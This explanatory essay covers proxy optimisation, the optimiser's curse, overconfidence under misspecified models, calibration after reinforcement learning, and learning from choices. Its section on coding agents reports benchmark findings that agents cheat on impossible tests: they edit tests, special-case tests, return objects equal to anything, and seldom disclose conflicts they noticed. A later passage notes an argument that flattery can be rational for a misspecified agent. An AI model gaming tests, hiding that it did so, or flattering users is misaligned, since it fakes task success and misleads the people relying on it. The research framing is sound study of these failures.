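Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the peak gain only slowly. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √log M, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%. The experimental results fitted a curve of this shape very well. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

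Researchers usually assess a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the more accurate reward model can be the worse one to train against. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered immediately produced story-writing models that reached higher peak ratings from a separate gold judge.

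In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating, which works like a chess rating, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. An untrained judge of the same size produced a writer rated 542 at the same point. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Consistent with this, most of Karwowski and colleagues' random proxies never caused a drop.

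### Coding agents and impossible tests

Current AI agents are capable enough to manipulate a proxy. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often they do so when writing software. The true goal is code that meets a written specification, and the proxy is whether the code passes a set of tests. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two existing collections of programming tasks so that they contradicted the specification. An agent could then pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

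The study used 349 tasks that involved fixing real software projects and 103 self-contained programming problems. Each task had two versions, one in which a single test expected a wrong answer and one in which two tests contradicted each other. The agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

On the software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with a single wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and o3 on 49%. There was far less cheating on the self-contained problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with a single wrong test.

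On the contradictory software tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder was mainly test editing. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or created an object that evaluated as equal to anything compared with it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this cheating is a cobra effect in which the agent manipulates the measure directly.

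Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them but did not prevent the other tricks, another case of the closest unblocked strategy. Letting agents stop and ask for human help worked better for OpenAI's models. On the contradictory software tasks, it reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Some of this behaviour may reflect confusion about what the user wants. On the contradictory self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 20 small tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts. When they added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, none of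 the seven models they tried cheated.

Confusion can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's 54% on the software projects came under strict instructions. In Ozer and Nti's main experiment, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that contradictory tests can lead an agent to make a repair and openly declare it, which is hardly cheating. They built tasks that look achievable and make clear that the user expects honest work, then planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing another candidate's answer. Across ten categories of task, nine current agents had average cheating rates from 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 78% (Grok 4.7).

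Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, though every model attempted to cheat some of the time (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter too.

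## Why the forecasts can look confident

A system that has settled on a harmful action may forecast the results confidently and correctly. After 400 observations of each option, the health office's system gives full closure a 99.98% chance of scoring higher than partial closure and predicts a score between 53 and 57 for it. Full closure does score higher, at 55.

### Accurate forecasts of the proxy

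Those forecasts are about recorded infections, so the residents' loss of 60 points doesn't contradict them. An official would be wrong to read 99.98% as the chance that full closure is the right decision.

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if the events it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Checking the system's calibration wouldn't expose the problem. After the closure, recorded infections would fall as predicted, which would improve the system's track record and give officials more reason to trust its next recommendation. Similarly, a coding agent whose program recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer can be correctly certain of passing.

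### The optimiser's curse

A forecast can also be too high on the proxy itself, like the estimate of about 58 for the best-looking of the ten versions of partial closure. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased before the choice.

Suppose every option has a true value of 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The standard deviation of these errors is the *standard error*. The highest estimate then has the following averages.

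| Number of options | Standard error 1 | Standard error 0.5 (4 times the data) | Standard error 0.1 (100 times the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

More data therefore shrink the bias, but not the gap between the proxy and the goal.

The bias also shrinks when some options are better than others. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options and corrects a simulation error that had made the originals too low. If the options' true values are one standard error apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, and the system picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the average shortfall is 0.07, and the system picks the best option 98% of the time.

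In a 2026 post also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is more about the forecast than the decision, because the optimiser expects too much from its choice but isn't necessarily choosing badly. That is true when all the estimates are equally reliable. When they aren't, the system may choose badly too. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 either way, and they range from 36 to 60. The tenth has an accurate label of 50. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, five fewer than the tenth box holds.

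### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes how the true values of such options usually vary. If both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, then

corrected estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (V − m),

where V is the original estimate, s is its standard error, and m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the true values. The less reliable an estimate is, the further the formula pulls it towards m.

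Suppose the true values of partial closures have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. One version has an estimate of 58 with a standard error of 5, and another has an estimate of 56 with a standard error of 2. The corrected estimates are 54.0 and 55.2, so the office should switch to the second version.

The correction requires knowing how much the true values vary and how large the errors are. If the office wrongly believed that the true values had a standard deviation of 20, the formula would only reduce 58 to 57.5. *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that people often lack this information, in which case the corrections are distorted instead of the estimates. A commenter replies that the curse leaves optimisers disappointed but still better off on average than people who don't optimise, at least under fairly weak assumptions about the errors.

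The office can learn about the spread of the true values from the estimates, an approach statisticians call hierarchical modelling. If the ten estimates have a standard deviation of about 5 and each has a standard error of 5, the errors alone can account for the variation. The true values are then probably close together, and the corrected estimate for the winner will be near 50.

None of this would rescue the office from full closure. The estimate of 55 was right, so there is almost nothing to correct.

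### Errors that more data don't remove

The winner's curse fades with more data only if the prediction errors shrink too. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct a case where the errors persist. A treatment can have any strength from 0 to 100. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the benefit rises in a straight line to 100 points at a strength of 99, then drops to zero at a strength of 100. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data on every strength fits a straight line through zero.

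The line is never wrong by more than 1.5 points up to a strength of 99, and it accounts for about 96% of the variation in benefit. But because it slopes upwards, it is highest at the maximum strength of 100, so the system chooses that. The forecast benefit there is 99.5, but the actual benefit is zero.

Analysts often guard against an inflated forecast by choosing the action with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other. Here both halves give the same line, so the check also returns 99.5. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single treatment, but they worry that real decisions involve many variables, so there are far more places where a generally accurate model can be badly wrong.

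They tested this in a simulation of refugee resettlement, where agencies want to send each person to a city with good job prospects. They designed the simulation so that no way of assigning people to cities could raise the expected employment rate, but a standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. Studies of refugee matching that evaluate their policies in a similar way had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those gains may still be partly real. One of the research teams has begun to re-estimate its results with a method that avoids the problem, and the early results are promising.

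That method uses only past cases in which a random assignment happened to match what the new policy would have chosen. It avoids guessing what would have happened otherwise, but matches can be so scarce that the estimate is very noisy.

Bastani and colleagues also searched ten years of *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler's article. They found 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the size of the improvement. In 53, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of those intervals accounted for an optimiser having picked the policy.

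### The least-wrong hypothesis

The straight-line model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true. A Bayesian system with such a model can still become certain. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Robert Berk with the first study, in 1966, of what happens to the posterior as data accumulate. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which is the least wrong one available.

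Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 42% of the time and that it comes up 60% of the time. The 42% hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds in its favour are about 1,700 to one. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, they are more than 10³² to one. The odds can grow without limit even though both hypotheses are false, because they only compare the two hypotheses with each other.

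*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends Berk's result to much richer models, but only under certain conditions. According to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and Langford found a case with infinitely many hypotheses in which the posterior always puts most of its probability on some bad hypothesis, though which one keeps changing. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses the case where a system's own actions determine what data it sees, which can change which hypothesis is least wrong.

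*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the influence of a wrong prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally can't fix a wrong model. A wrong model can also misstate the uncertainty. Suppose the office's system assumes that its infection counts have a standard deviation of 10 when the real figure is 20. Its estimates are right on average, but its 95% intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the true value only 67% of the time. More data narrows the intervals, but they still contain the true value only 67% of the time.

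One repair that Jewson reviews is a *tempered* posterior, which raises the likelihood (the part of the calculation that comes from the data) to a power w below 1. In this example, w = 1/4 makes the intervals exactly the right width. Choosing w requires some outside evidence of how wrong the model is, and when a model has several parameters, generally no single w suits them all.

### Certainty that flips between datasets

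Berk's result favours the closest hypothesis, so a tie for closest might be expected to leave the system undecided. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that the opposite can happen. They toss a fair coin and compare two equally wrong models, one that gives heads a 40% chance and one that gives it 60%. With equal prior probabilities, the odds in favour of the 40% model after x heads in n tosses are

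(0.4 / 0.6)^(2x − n).

The exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference averages zero for a fair coin, but its typical size after n tosses is √n, so the odds become more extreme with more tosses.

| Tosses | Share of datasets that leave both models with a probability above 1% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

Now suppose the health office traces each infection to either a school or a workplace, and that the two are in fact equally common. It has only two models, one in which schools cause 40% of infections and one in which they cause 60%. In one outbreak, 520 of 1,000 traced infections come from schools, which could easily happen by chance. The system favours the 60% model by 11 million to one and recommends closing schools. In the next outbreak the figure is 480, and the system favours the 40% model by the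 same odds and targets workplaces instead. Anyone who saw only one of these recommendations would think the evidence for it was overwhelming.

This happens when the models are equally wrong and make different predictions. If the best versions of two models predict the same thing, the posterior still varies from one dataset to the next, but it doesn't always go to an extreme. Yang and Zhu give the example of an accurate weighing balance and two models of it. In one model the balance reads too high by some unknown amount, and in the other it reads too low. With enough data, the best version of each model has almost no error in the balance, and a careful analyst would notice that the two models agree.

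Overconfidence can also occur when the models are only nearly tied. With models of 42% and 60%, the closer one eventually dominates, but after 1,000 tosses the worse one has a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem depends on the models erring in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 40% with 42%, which err in the same direction, the closer model dominated.

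Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods for working out evolutionary trees from DNA often give a tree a probability close to 100%, even when different analyses of the same species support different trees. They simulated DNA from a known tree, then analysed it with a model that wrongly assumed every position evolves at the same rate. With sequences 10,000 positions long, the analysis gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in 16.6% of the datasets.

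Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, report similar overconfidence in well-known applications in economics and neuroscience. They expect overconfidence when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, are very flexible, or underestimate the variability of the data.

### Less extreme weights

One proposed correction is the *bagged posterior*. The analyst randomly resamples the original data many times, with replacement, calculates a posterior for each new dataset and averages the posteriors. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, found that when all the models are wrong, this gives more reproducible results and favours the best model more reliably. When one of the models is right, bagging is slightly too cautious.

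Another approach, *stacking*, finds the mixture of models that predicts best, without trying to determine which model is true. Gelman considers it much better than ordinary Bayesian averaging for combining separate models. The methods give very different answers for the outbreak with 520 infections from schools.

| Method | Weight on the 60% model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 99.99999% |
| Tempered posterior (w = 1/4) | 98% |
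| Bagged posterior | about 90% |
| Stacking | about 60% |

Tempering only slows the growth of the odds, so with enough data it would also give an extreme answer. Bagging gives moderate weights much more often, but in about one in five large datasets it would still give one of the models a weight of 90% or more. Stacking comes closest to the truth here, because a 60/40 mixture of the two models attributes 52% of infections to schools.

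The office could also add a model in which schools and workplaces are equally common sources of infection. With 520 infections from schools, the odds would favour this model over the 60% model by about 220,000 to one. But this fix works only if someone thinks of the missing model. Yang and Zhu note that for evolutionary trees, the equivalent addition may be biologically implausible and makes the result extremely sensitive to the prior.

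A simpler check, which needs no new model, is to compare each model's predictions with the data. The 60% model predicts about 600 infections from schools, with a standard deviation of about 15, so a count of 520 is more than five standard deviations too low. The 40% model fits even worse. This check would reject both models, although the posterior puts almost all its probability on one of them.

### Confidence after reinforcement learning

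A language model's confidence can also come from its training. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, a wrong answer receives the same score however confident the model was. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that such training often makes calibration worse.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its own answers. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

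To compare confidence with accuracy, they grouped answers by confidence. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. They also reported a measure of over-confidence that includes only the groups whose confidence is too high. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across five sets of problems. The paper's text gives these as the figures for AIME24, a set of competition problems, but its results table gives a rise from 0.431 to 0.505 for that set.

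The ordinary calibration error fell, from 0.311 to 0.248 on average, because accuracy improved from 49.0% to 60.4%. But the model became more over-confident in the groups where its confidence was too high. When Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence as a number instead, over-confidence fell during training, from 0.426 to 0.363. Whether over-confidence rises or falls therefore depends on how one measures confidence.

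Confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right on both measures. Using token probabilities, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 80% to 75%. Using stated confidence, it fell from 61% to 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also found that GRPO improved accuracy while making a model more confident in its wrong answers. It attributes this partly to GRPO giving every token in a successful answer the same credit, including tokens that contributed nothing. The limits GRPO places on each update also tend to favour increases in probability over decreases.

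### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations. The first is a proposition that, without a bonus for varied answers, any policy with the highest expected accuracy always gives a single answer. They rely on the corner theorem of linear programming, but the proposition does not account for ties between correct answers, which Dymetman pointed out. They acknowledge these ties in their appendix, then consider only the corners. Certainty about a correct answer is also not over-confidence, so to explain over-confidence they need the further argument that certainty carries over to similar questions on which the answer is wrong.

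The second explanation is a conflict between two directions of training. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to an answer. Ma and colleagues assume that the model is over-confident and that its correct answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. They then measure how far the direction that improves accuracy agrees with the direction that improves calibration:

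agreement = −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ).

Here ℓ is the calibration loss and c is the model's average confidence. For an over-confident model, more confidence means more loss, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. The covariance is also positive by assumption, so the agreement is negative.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 in its correct answers and 0.90 in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.92, far too high for 40% accuracy. It could lower the average by giving low-confidence answers more often, but those are more likely to be wrong.

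The derivation assumes that accuracy stays fixed while calibration improves. If the same model instead learned to be right 50% of the time, its average confidence would rise only to 0.925, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 0.52 to 0.425. Raising accuracy can therefore improve calibration, which is consistent with the fall in the ordinary calibration error. The proposition is better evidence of a problem with one way of lowering confidence than of an unavoidable trade-off.

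An existing method called RLCR puts both aims into one reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formula as

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is now the confidence the model states for that answer. A model that is right with probability p does best by stating c = p, which earns p² on average. Honest confidence and higher accuracy both pay, so any conflict must arise during training and not from the reward's ideal solution.

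### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues propose a method called DCPO that keeps the two rewards apart:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a number for its confidence.
2. The reward for a correct answer affects only the tokens before the marker.
3. The confidence reward affects only the tokens after it, and is higher the closer the number is to a target.
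4. The target is halfway between the share of the group's answers that were correct and the result for this particular answer.

If two of eight answers are correct, the target is 0.625 for each correct answer and 0.125 for each wrong one. Across all eight answers, the targets average 0.25, the true success rate. But the confidence reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which favours the median target over the average. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by stating 0.125, half its real success rate. The paper's proof that separate training gives correct confidence assumes a different kind of loss that doesn't have this flaw.

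The method still worked well in the experiments. For this table, each model outputs its confidence as a number, and the figures are averages over the five problem sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

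DCPO and RLCR have similar calibration, so DCPO's main advantage is accuracy. On average, RLCR is only slightly less accurate than GRPO under the same prompt. Ma and colleagues emphasise RLCR's drop on AIME24, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the drop is about two problems. Better evidence for separating the two rewards comes from a version of DCPO that combined them. Its accuracy was 57.3% and its calibration error was 0.258.

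A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, remained badly over-confident after DCPO training. It got 5% of the AIME24 problems right with a calibration error of 0.367, half its error after GRPO. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) takes up the idea of learning confidence separately, using the record of a model's successes and failures during training.

In all these experiments, confidence means the chance that an automatic checker will accept the answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore predicts only how often its answers will pass the checker, which may be a poor proxy.

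### What to ask of a confident forecast

A percentage can describe different events. A figure of 99.98% might be the chance that an option prevents more recorded infections than any other, that one model fits better than another, or that a checker will accept an answer. If nobody has forecast how a closure would affect schooling, anyone recommending the closure should say so beside the percentage.

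How far to trust a winning option's estimate depends on how many others it beat, how large the errors were and whether anyone has measured it again since. A new pilot of the winning version of partial closure would give an estimate of 50 on average, because the luck that helped it win wouldn't carry over. The new data have to come from using the option, because rerunning the straight-line model on another half of the old records would produce 99.5 again.

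To judge confidence in a model, a reader needs to know what the alternatives were and whether the favoured model could plausibly have produced the data. If the confidence comes from a language model, the reader needs to know how often answers with that level of confidence have been wrong on questions of similar difficulty, and whether the test came before or after the latest training. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.054 on MATH-500, a relatively easy set of problems, and 0.469 on the much harder AIME25.

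## How the result depends on what is missing from the model

In the school and workplace example, the office became almost certain of a false model because the true one wasn't on its list. A system can also lack a better option, correct information about what people were free to choose, or any data on the actions it has stopped taking. Some of these gaps cause serious harm, others make no difference, and a few protect people by accident.

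### Missing options

Suppose the health office's objective stays fixed and only the actions available to it change. Vaccination has a proxy score of 60 and is worth 50 to residents. Stopping all testing has a proxy score of 100, because clinics then record no infections, but is worth −80 to residents.

| Menu | Option chosen | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four options | Full closure | 55 | −60 |
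| Without full closure | Partial closure | 50 | 30 |
| With vaccination added | Vaccination | 60 | 50 |
| With "stop testing" added | Stop testing | 100 | −80 |
| With both added | Stop testing | 100 | −80 |

A longer menu can't lower the highest proxy score, because all the old options are still available. The true value can rise or fall, and it varies by 130 points across these menus even though the office applies the same rule to each.

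Adding a good option helps only if it also scores highest on the proxy. If the office could hand out masks, with a proxy score of 54 and a true value of 45, the system would still order full closure, which scores 55 on the proxy.

An official who defends the closure by saying there was no alternative is therefore making a claim about the options in the model. Perhaps nobody thought of vaccination. Even among the original options, partial closure was available and worth 90 points more to residents, so the official can only mean that no option scored higher on the proxy.

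When developers of coding agents remove known shortcuts from training tasks, the agents have fewer actions to choose from. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), this reduced the reward advantage of several shortcuts, but an agent's success could still depend on looking for others, such as a published fix. The developers therefore also monitored what each agent looked up.

### Inferring a goal from people's choices

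Because goals are hard to write down, designers sometimes have a system infer them from what people do. The inference depends on which options those people were choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, because of their flashy packaging, and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

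The usual method assumes that people choose well but not perfectly. If a person has goal θ and chooses from a set of options C, the probability of choosing c is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where r is the value of an option under goal θ, β measures how reliably the person picks the best one, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. The system then uses Bayes' rule to favour the goals that make the observed choice likely. The options the person rejected matter because they are all in the sum.

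Suppose the office uses its system to learn what the mayor of a nearby town values. The system assigns a probability of one half to each of two possible goals.

| Response | Value if the mayor wants what is best for residents | Value if the mayor dislikes restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted testing | 20 | −10 |
| Partial closure | 30 | −15 |
| Full closure | −60 | −60 |

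The mayor in fact wants what is best for residents. But during the last outbreak the town had no test kits and no legal power to order a partial closure, so the mayor could only do nothing or close everything, and did nothing. With β at 0.1, the system's conclusion depends on which options it assumes the mayor had.

| Assumed menu | Chance of doing nothing if the mayor wants what is best | Chance of doing nothing if the mayor dislikes restrictions | Resulting probability that the mayor dislikes restrictions |
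|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing or full closure (correct) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 50% |
| All four responses | 3.5% | 63% | 95% |

With the correct menu, the system learns nothing, because either kind of mayor would have done the same. With the wider menu, it assigns a fairly high probability to the mayor disliking restrictions. If the town later gets test kits and the power to order partial closures, the system with the correct menu will recommend a partial closure. The system with the wider menu will recommend doing nothing, which leaves residents 30 points worse off. More data of the same kind make the mistake worse. After three such outbreaks, the odds in favour of the wrong goal are about 5,700 to one.

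### Which wrong menus do harm

Freedman and colleagues set aside cases where a person chooses an option outside the set the system assumes is available, because the system can then detect that its assumptions are wrong. They sort the other cases by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the assumed set of options differs from the real one.

They tested each class in simulations of a robot crossing a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava. The true reward depended on how much lava the robot touched, how many steps it took and whether it reached a goal square. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their own menu, and the robot inferred how much the person cared about lava and time. *Regret* is the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong menu instead of the right one, so it is negative if the wrong menu helped.

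| Class | Was the best option available to the person? | How the assumed menu differs from the real one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Lacks some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Has extra options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Has extra options | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong menu often made no difference to the robot's performance. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7.

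In one B3 example, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed menu included that route but not the worse one, and every other route on the menu was shorter and had less lava. The robot therefore concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when they actually wanted the opposite. This can't happen in B2 if the person had a real choice, because the assumed menu then also includes the routes they rejected.

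The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this symmetry holds whenever the person would make the same choice from either of two menus. If the robot's regret is r when it assumes the first menu but the second is real, its regret is −r when the menus are swapped. The average regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. The theorem doesn't cover the mayor's case because the mayor would have chosen partial closure from the wider menu.

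In a test of a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this led to a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large menu, which makes the helpful class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The mayor's case (B2) shows that a large menu can still mislead. The advice is also based on only 24 simulated cases per class, with menus drawn mostly at random, whereas people's real blind spots are not random.

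Economists face the same difficulty when they infer preferences from purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) points out that they can't infer preferences from choices in the usual way when they don't observe the buyer's options. Its method assumes only a minimum number of options for each buyer. Treating the options as known can change the results considerably. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), researchers estimated the market shares that brands would have if buyers considered all of them. In one market, the leading brand's estimated share was 29% when the researchers treated buyers' options as known, but 10%, in fourth place, when they treated them as unknown.

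Assuming that people choose well but not perfectly gives some protection against errors like these. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that this assumption tolerates a range of mistakes about how people choose, whereas assuming that they always choose the best option tolerates none.

A system can also account for people's mistaken beliefs. In an experiment in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people wanted the same thing from a robot, but only one thought it could move through walls. They compared short stretches of its behaviour, judging each by its reward and by what they expected to happen afterwards. The researchers modelled those expectations separately and recovered the same goal from both people's choices.

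### When a system's actions produce its data

By Berk's result, a system with a wrong model comes to believe its least-wrong hypothesis. If the system's actions affect the data it sees, which hypothesis is least wrong depends on what the system has been doing. This isn't a problem when predicting coin flips, because a coin lands the same way whatever anyone believes about it, but a firm that charges high prices learns only how many people buy at high prices.

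A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a state in which actions and beliefs support each other. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, who introduced the idea in 2016, define it by two conditions:

- **Optimality:** every action the agent uses is best given its beliefs.
- **Fit:** the agent believes only hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions it uses.

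If an agent's actions settle on a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But it can be far from the best action, because the second condition concerns only the data that the agent's own actions generate.

One example is a worker who overestimates their own ability. Output is (ability + effort) × return, plus random noise. Suppose the true ability and return are both 1, and the worker's payoff is output minus a²/2, where a is effort. The worker is certain that their ability is 3 and tries to learn the return. The best effort always equals the return, so the worker should choose 1.

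Suppose the worker starts with a correct estimate of the return, stays at each level of effort long enough to learn the average output, and then re-estimates the return using only data from that period.

| Period | Believed return, and so effort | Expected output | Actual output | Return that fits the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.43 |
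| 3 | 0.43 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 0.42 |
| Eventually | 0.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

The worker started with the right belief about the return but learned a wrong one. Having ruled out low ability as an explanation for low output, the worker could only blame the return. At the equilibrium, the worker earns 1.33 after the cost of effort, compared with 1.5 at the best level, and predicts average output exactly.

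The worker needs data from two levels of effort to detect the mistake. Raising effort from 0.41 to 1 increases output by 0.59, to 2, while the worker's model predicts an increase of only 0.24. But the worker believes the extra output wouldn't justify the extra effort, and so has no reason to try it.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same idea to AI models. It argues that if an agent's model is wrong, flattering users can be rational under that model even when honesty is the better policy.

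### How firmly a system can get stuck

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) identifies which equilibria last even if the agent sees a few surprising results. An action is *uniformly strict* if it is the only best action under every belief that best fits the data that action produces. The paper proves that an action is stable exactly when it is uniformly strict. Stable means that the agent settles on the action with a probability as close to 1 as we like, provided its beliefs start close enough to the best-fitting ones. This holds even for a patient agent that values experiments for what it might learn.

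In one of the paper's examples, a seller chooses a low output of 1 or a high output of 2. A competitor sees this choice and responds with an output of 1 or 2. The competitor produces 2 with probability 2/3 if the seller's output is low and 1/3 if it is high. The seller wrongly thinks the competitor can't see the choice. The seller's profit is its own output multiplied by (4.5 − total output).

| The seller's usual output | Average profit | Profit the seller expects from switching | Actual average profit from switching |
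|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| High | 2.33 | 2.17 | 1.83 |

Both outputs are uniformly strict. The seller has some chance of settling permanently on either one, as long as its starting belief rules out neither of the competitor's responses. A seller stuck on low output never discovers that the competitor would back down.

An agent can also get stuck when the truth is among its hypotheses. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank thinks the chance of an attack on its currency under a fixed exchange rate is either 10% or 90%. The true figure is 10%, and fixing the rate would be the better policy. But if the bank starts out confident enough in 90%, it lets the currency float and never gets evidence about attacks on a fixed rate. The bank is also wrong about how often booms occur, but that isn't what keeps it from learning about attacks.

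The health office would get stuck in the same way if it underestimated the value of vaccination and spent its whole budget on testing, because it would then get no data it could use to correct the estimate.

### When the choices never settle

A wrong model can also prevent a system from settling. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The monopolist correctly believes that a straight line fits sales at these two prices, but considers only lines that start too low and fall too slowly.

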